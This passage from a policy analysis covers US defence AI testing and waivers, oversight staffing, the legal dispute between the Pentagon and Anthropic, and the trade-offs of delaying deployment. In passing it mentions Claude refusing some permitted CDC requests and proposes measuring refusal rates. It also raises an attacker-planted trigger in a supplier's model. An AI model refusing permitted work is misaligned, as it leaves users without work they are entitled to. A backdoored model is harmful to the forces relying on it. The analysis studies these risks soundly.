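The legal requirement in the first row provides little assurance for decision aids, because a planning tool licensed from a software company may never count as a major weapons programme.

Some waivers would do no harm, such as skipping a security test that only repeats another office's. But the strategy doesn't require waivers to expire or the board to tell users which tests a system skipped. A commander could receive a tool without knowing that nobody had tried it in a realistic mission. The department could fix this with little effort by listing every waived test in the concept of employment.

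### The June memorandum and its deadlines

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June gives more weight to testing, though it too calls for speed. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The assurance pillar requires the four properties it defines and "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, argues that the memorandum only pays lip service to constitutional rights.

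The White House set deadlines for putting the assurance pillar into practice. By 3 September, officials were to produce a plan for secure computing that should include an AI test range, if money was available. By 3 October, the National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI. A joint strategy on AI risk and assurance and a training curriculum were due the same day.

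It is unclear how much of this the agencies have delivered. They had to send the test methods to two White House officials for review before publication, and they have to publish them only "where appropriate". Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether the methods were delivered on time or at all. The updated directive on autonomous weapons, also due on 3 September, does not appear to be public either.

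The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contract terms or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. These rules protect a headquarters from losing its planning software during a battle. They also protect test results, which no longer apply once a supplier changes the model.

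These terms could cause trouble if a supplier discovers a serious fault, such as a trigger that an attacker planted in its model. The supplier can't switch the model off in a military system, so it has to persuade an official to do so. A contract could name an officer, on call day and night, with the authority to withdraw the model.

Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits. An agency head can make an exception for up to a year, such as for testing or a critical mission, but must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The January strategy places no such limits on waivers of testing.

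### Three overseers and 378 uses

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the department's oversight of AI in October 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the department had reported 378 AI uses by February, each a specific scenario such as automatic target recognition. CDAO's Responsible AI Division was responsible for building trust in these systems through assessment, testing and monitoring. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the oversight office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

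If three people divided 378 uses equally, each would have less than two working days a year per use. Ten people would have about six days per use. The division doesn't have to examine every use itself, because the armed services and defence agencies do most of the work on responsible AI. But this requires good coordination, which GAO found lacking. GAO recommended that CDAO address the staffing problem and define who does what in its forum for resolving responsible AI issues and how often the forum meets. It also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on earlier recommendations about similar problems.

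Until August 2025, CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, whose office also houses the Barrier Removal Board. He therefore supervises both the office that should insist on assurance and the board that can waive it. This makes disputes quicker to settle, but a tester who objects to a waiver may have to appeal to the official whose board granted it.

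A separate GAO report found that the department was not prepared to contribute lessons from buying AI to a government-wide repository, because its policy didn't require anyone to collect them. These lessons could include contract terms on data rights and testing. If a programme office discovers too late that its contract gives testers no access to training data, it may have no routine way to warn the next office.

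The department has also cut its operational test office, which oversees the armed services' testing and reports to Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office reduced to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous size. He cited an internal review that found redundant functions not required by law. The budget request that Liang described would also cut the office's funding.

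These cuts mainly reduce independent scrutiny of tests rather than the number of tests, because the armed services have their own test agencies. Congress created the office by law, so the department can't abolish it, but it can leave the office with too few people to read the test plans properly.

### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

A supplier can also try to limit how a military uses its AI. The dispute between the department and Anthropic is the best-documented case, largely because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

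US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of the limits but kept those two prohibitions.

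Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in domestic surveillance. In emails to Michael, Amodei said the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

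The department's main reason was that the President and his appointees, rather than a company, should decide which lawful operations to conduct. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

Michael also reported that Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it. Michael concluded that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war.

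On the evidence before the court, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits on use. It could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. A new version had to pass tests by the department and cloud providers. The limits were therefore only promises in a contract, and Anthropic could not check whether the department kept them.

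A model can still refuse a request because of its training, without any action by the company. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. A military can measure how often a model refuses. It might require that the model refuse fewer than one in 1,000 permitted requests, which a computer could test in hours.

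On 27 February, after talks failed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Department of Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. US forces attacked Iran the next day, reportedly using Claude through the Maven targeting system.

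That use also shows how little the dispute affected decision support. Neither of Anthropic's two limits stopped Claude from helping people choose targets.

### What the courts decided

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

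Lin also found the department's conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Three days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions, as a product essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Lin noted that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

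In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected on behalf of the America First Policy Institute that the court gave too little weight to operational uncertainty. Thayer argued that a military can't plan properly around an essential tool if its maker reserves control over lawful uses.

A federal appeals court in Washington took a similar view on 25 September and upheld the other designation, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain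 risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces its own restrictions does not pose the kind of risk this law covers.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the department's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

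The judges ruled on whether the department could lawfully exclude a supplier in this way. Neither court decided whether language models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons, or which uses should be off limits. Hegseth's strategy called for "any lawful use" terms in all the department's AI contracts within 180 days, by 8 July. Under such terms, only the law and the department's own policy limit how it uses a model. The law reserves few decisions to people when software only gives advice, so the department mostly sets its own limits on decision aids.

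A supplier is poorly suited to fill that gap. It knows how its model fails, but it can't see the missions, nobody elected it, and the department can replace it with a company that sets fewer conditions. The department knows the missions but has an interest in approving its own plans. Courts can act only when someone sues, often months later. Congress can set limits that neither a supplier nor the Barrier Removal Board can waive, but it works slowly and its rules may become outdated. It would be reasonable for Congress to set the firm limits and for suppliers to tell the department's testers how their models fail.

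### Whether delay is the greater risk

The harm from delaying a new model can outweigh the benefits of testing it. Suppose a headquarters summarises 1,000 reports a day with a tested model that gets 10% of them wrong, and a new model is expected to get only 5% wrong. If the staff spends 30 days testing the new model before using it, the old one will produce 1,500 more faulty summaries than the new one would have if it performed as expected.

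But the new model might have a hidden fault that raises its error rate to 40%. If nobody notices for a month, using it immediately will produce 9,000 more faulty summaries than keeping the old one. Using it immediately is then better on average only if the chance of such a fault is below one in seven.

For a leading model that many companies already use for similar work, the chance may well be lower than that, so Hegseth's argument is quite strong for routine summaries. It is much weaker for missile warning, where one error in the first week could outweigh years of better performance.

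Speed matters for assurance too. If an opponent changes its camouflage every four weeks and retesting takes six, the approved model will always be out of date. The strategy aims to collect feedback from operators within days and release updates faster than an opponent can adapt, which could also fix faults sooner.

The opposing argument is that untested systems fail, or that people don't trust them enough to use them. The department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, as described by GAO, presented assurance as a way to overcome hesitancy and speed up adoption. Some evidence fits this argument. For example, test pilots kept switching off a dogfighting program that had won in simulation.

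The claim about disuse is less convincing for language models. More than a billion people use AI, and few of them waited for test results before they started. Headquarters staff may be more likely to trust an untested model too much than too little.

Both camps want real users to try systems early. They disagree about whether a system must pass a test before people rely on it, and about whether testers can stop a release.

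### Testing without a long wait

A shared test range could save much time. If 20 headquarters each spend a week testing a new model on the same basic tasks, most of those 20 weeks are duplicated work. A shared range could run those tests once and leave each headquarters to test its own documents, displays and staff. The June memorandum's range would serve this purpose if Congress pays for it, and the compromise defence bill includes regional test hubs. But a gap in the shared tests would affect every headquarters at once.

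Testers could also start before a model's public release. Britain's AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so suppliers can evidently arrange early access. Starting a month early would double the time available without breaking Hegseth's 30-day rule.

Staged release limits the damage from faults that the tests miss. The headquarters in the example could give the new model only 50 of its 1,000 daily reports for a week and have people check every summary it writes. A sound model would get two or three wrong on the first day and the faulty one about 20, so the staff would notice the fault almost immediately. Keeping the old model for the other 950 reports would add about 330 errors over the week, compared with 1,500 from the month's wait.

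A week's trial would still miss rare faults. If a fault affects one report in 1,000, it has only about a 30% chance of appearing at least once in 350 summaries. A staged release also reveals little about how the model would perform in conditions that occur only in war. The headquarters therefore needs a quick way to return to the old model. The strategy's requirement for modular designs, in which engineers can replace one component without rebuilding the rest, should make that easier.

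The department could also use waivers to postpone tests instead of cancelling them. The board could let a headquarters use a new model for routine summaries straight away, under a waiver that names the missing test and the officer who accepted the risk. The waiver would expire after 90 days unless testers had completed the test.
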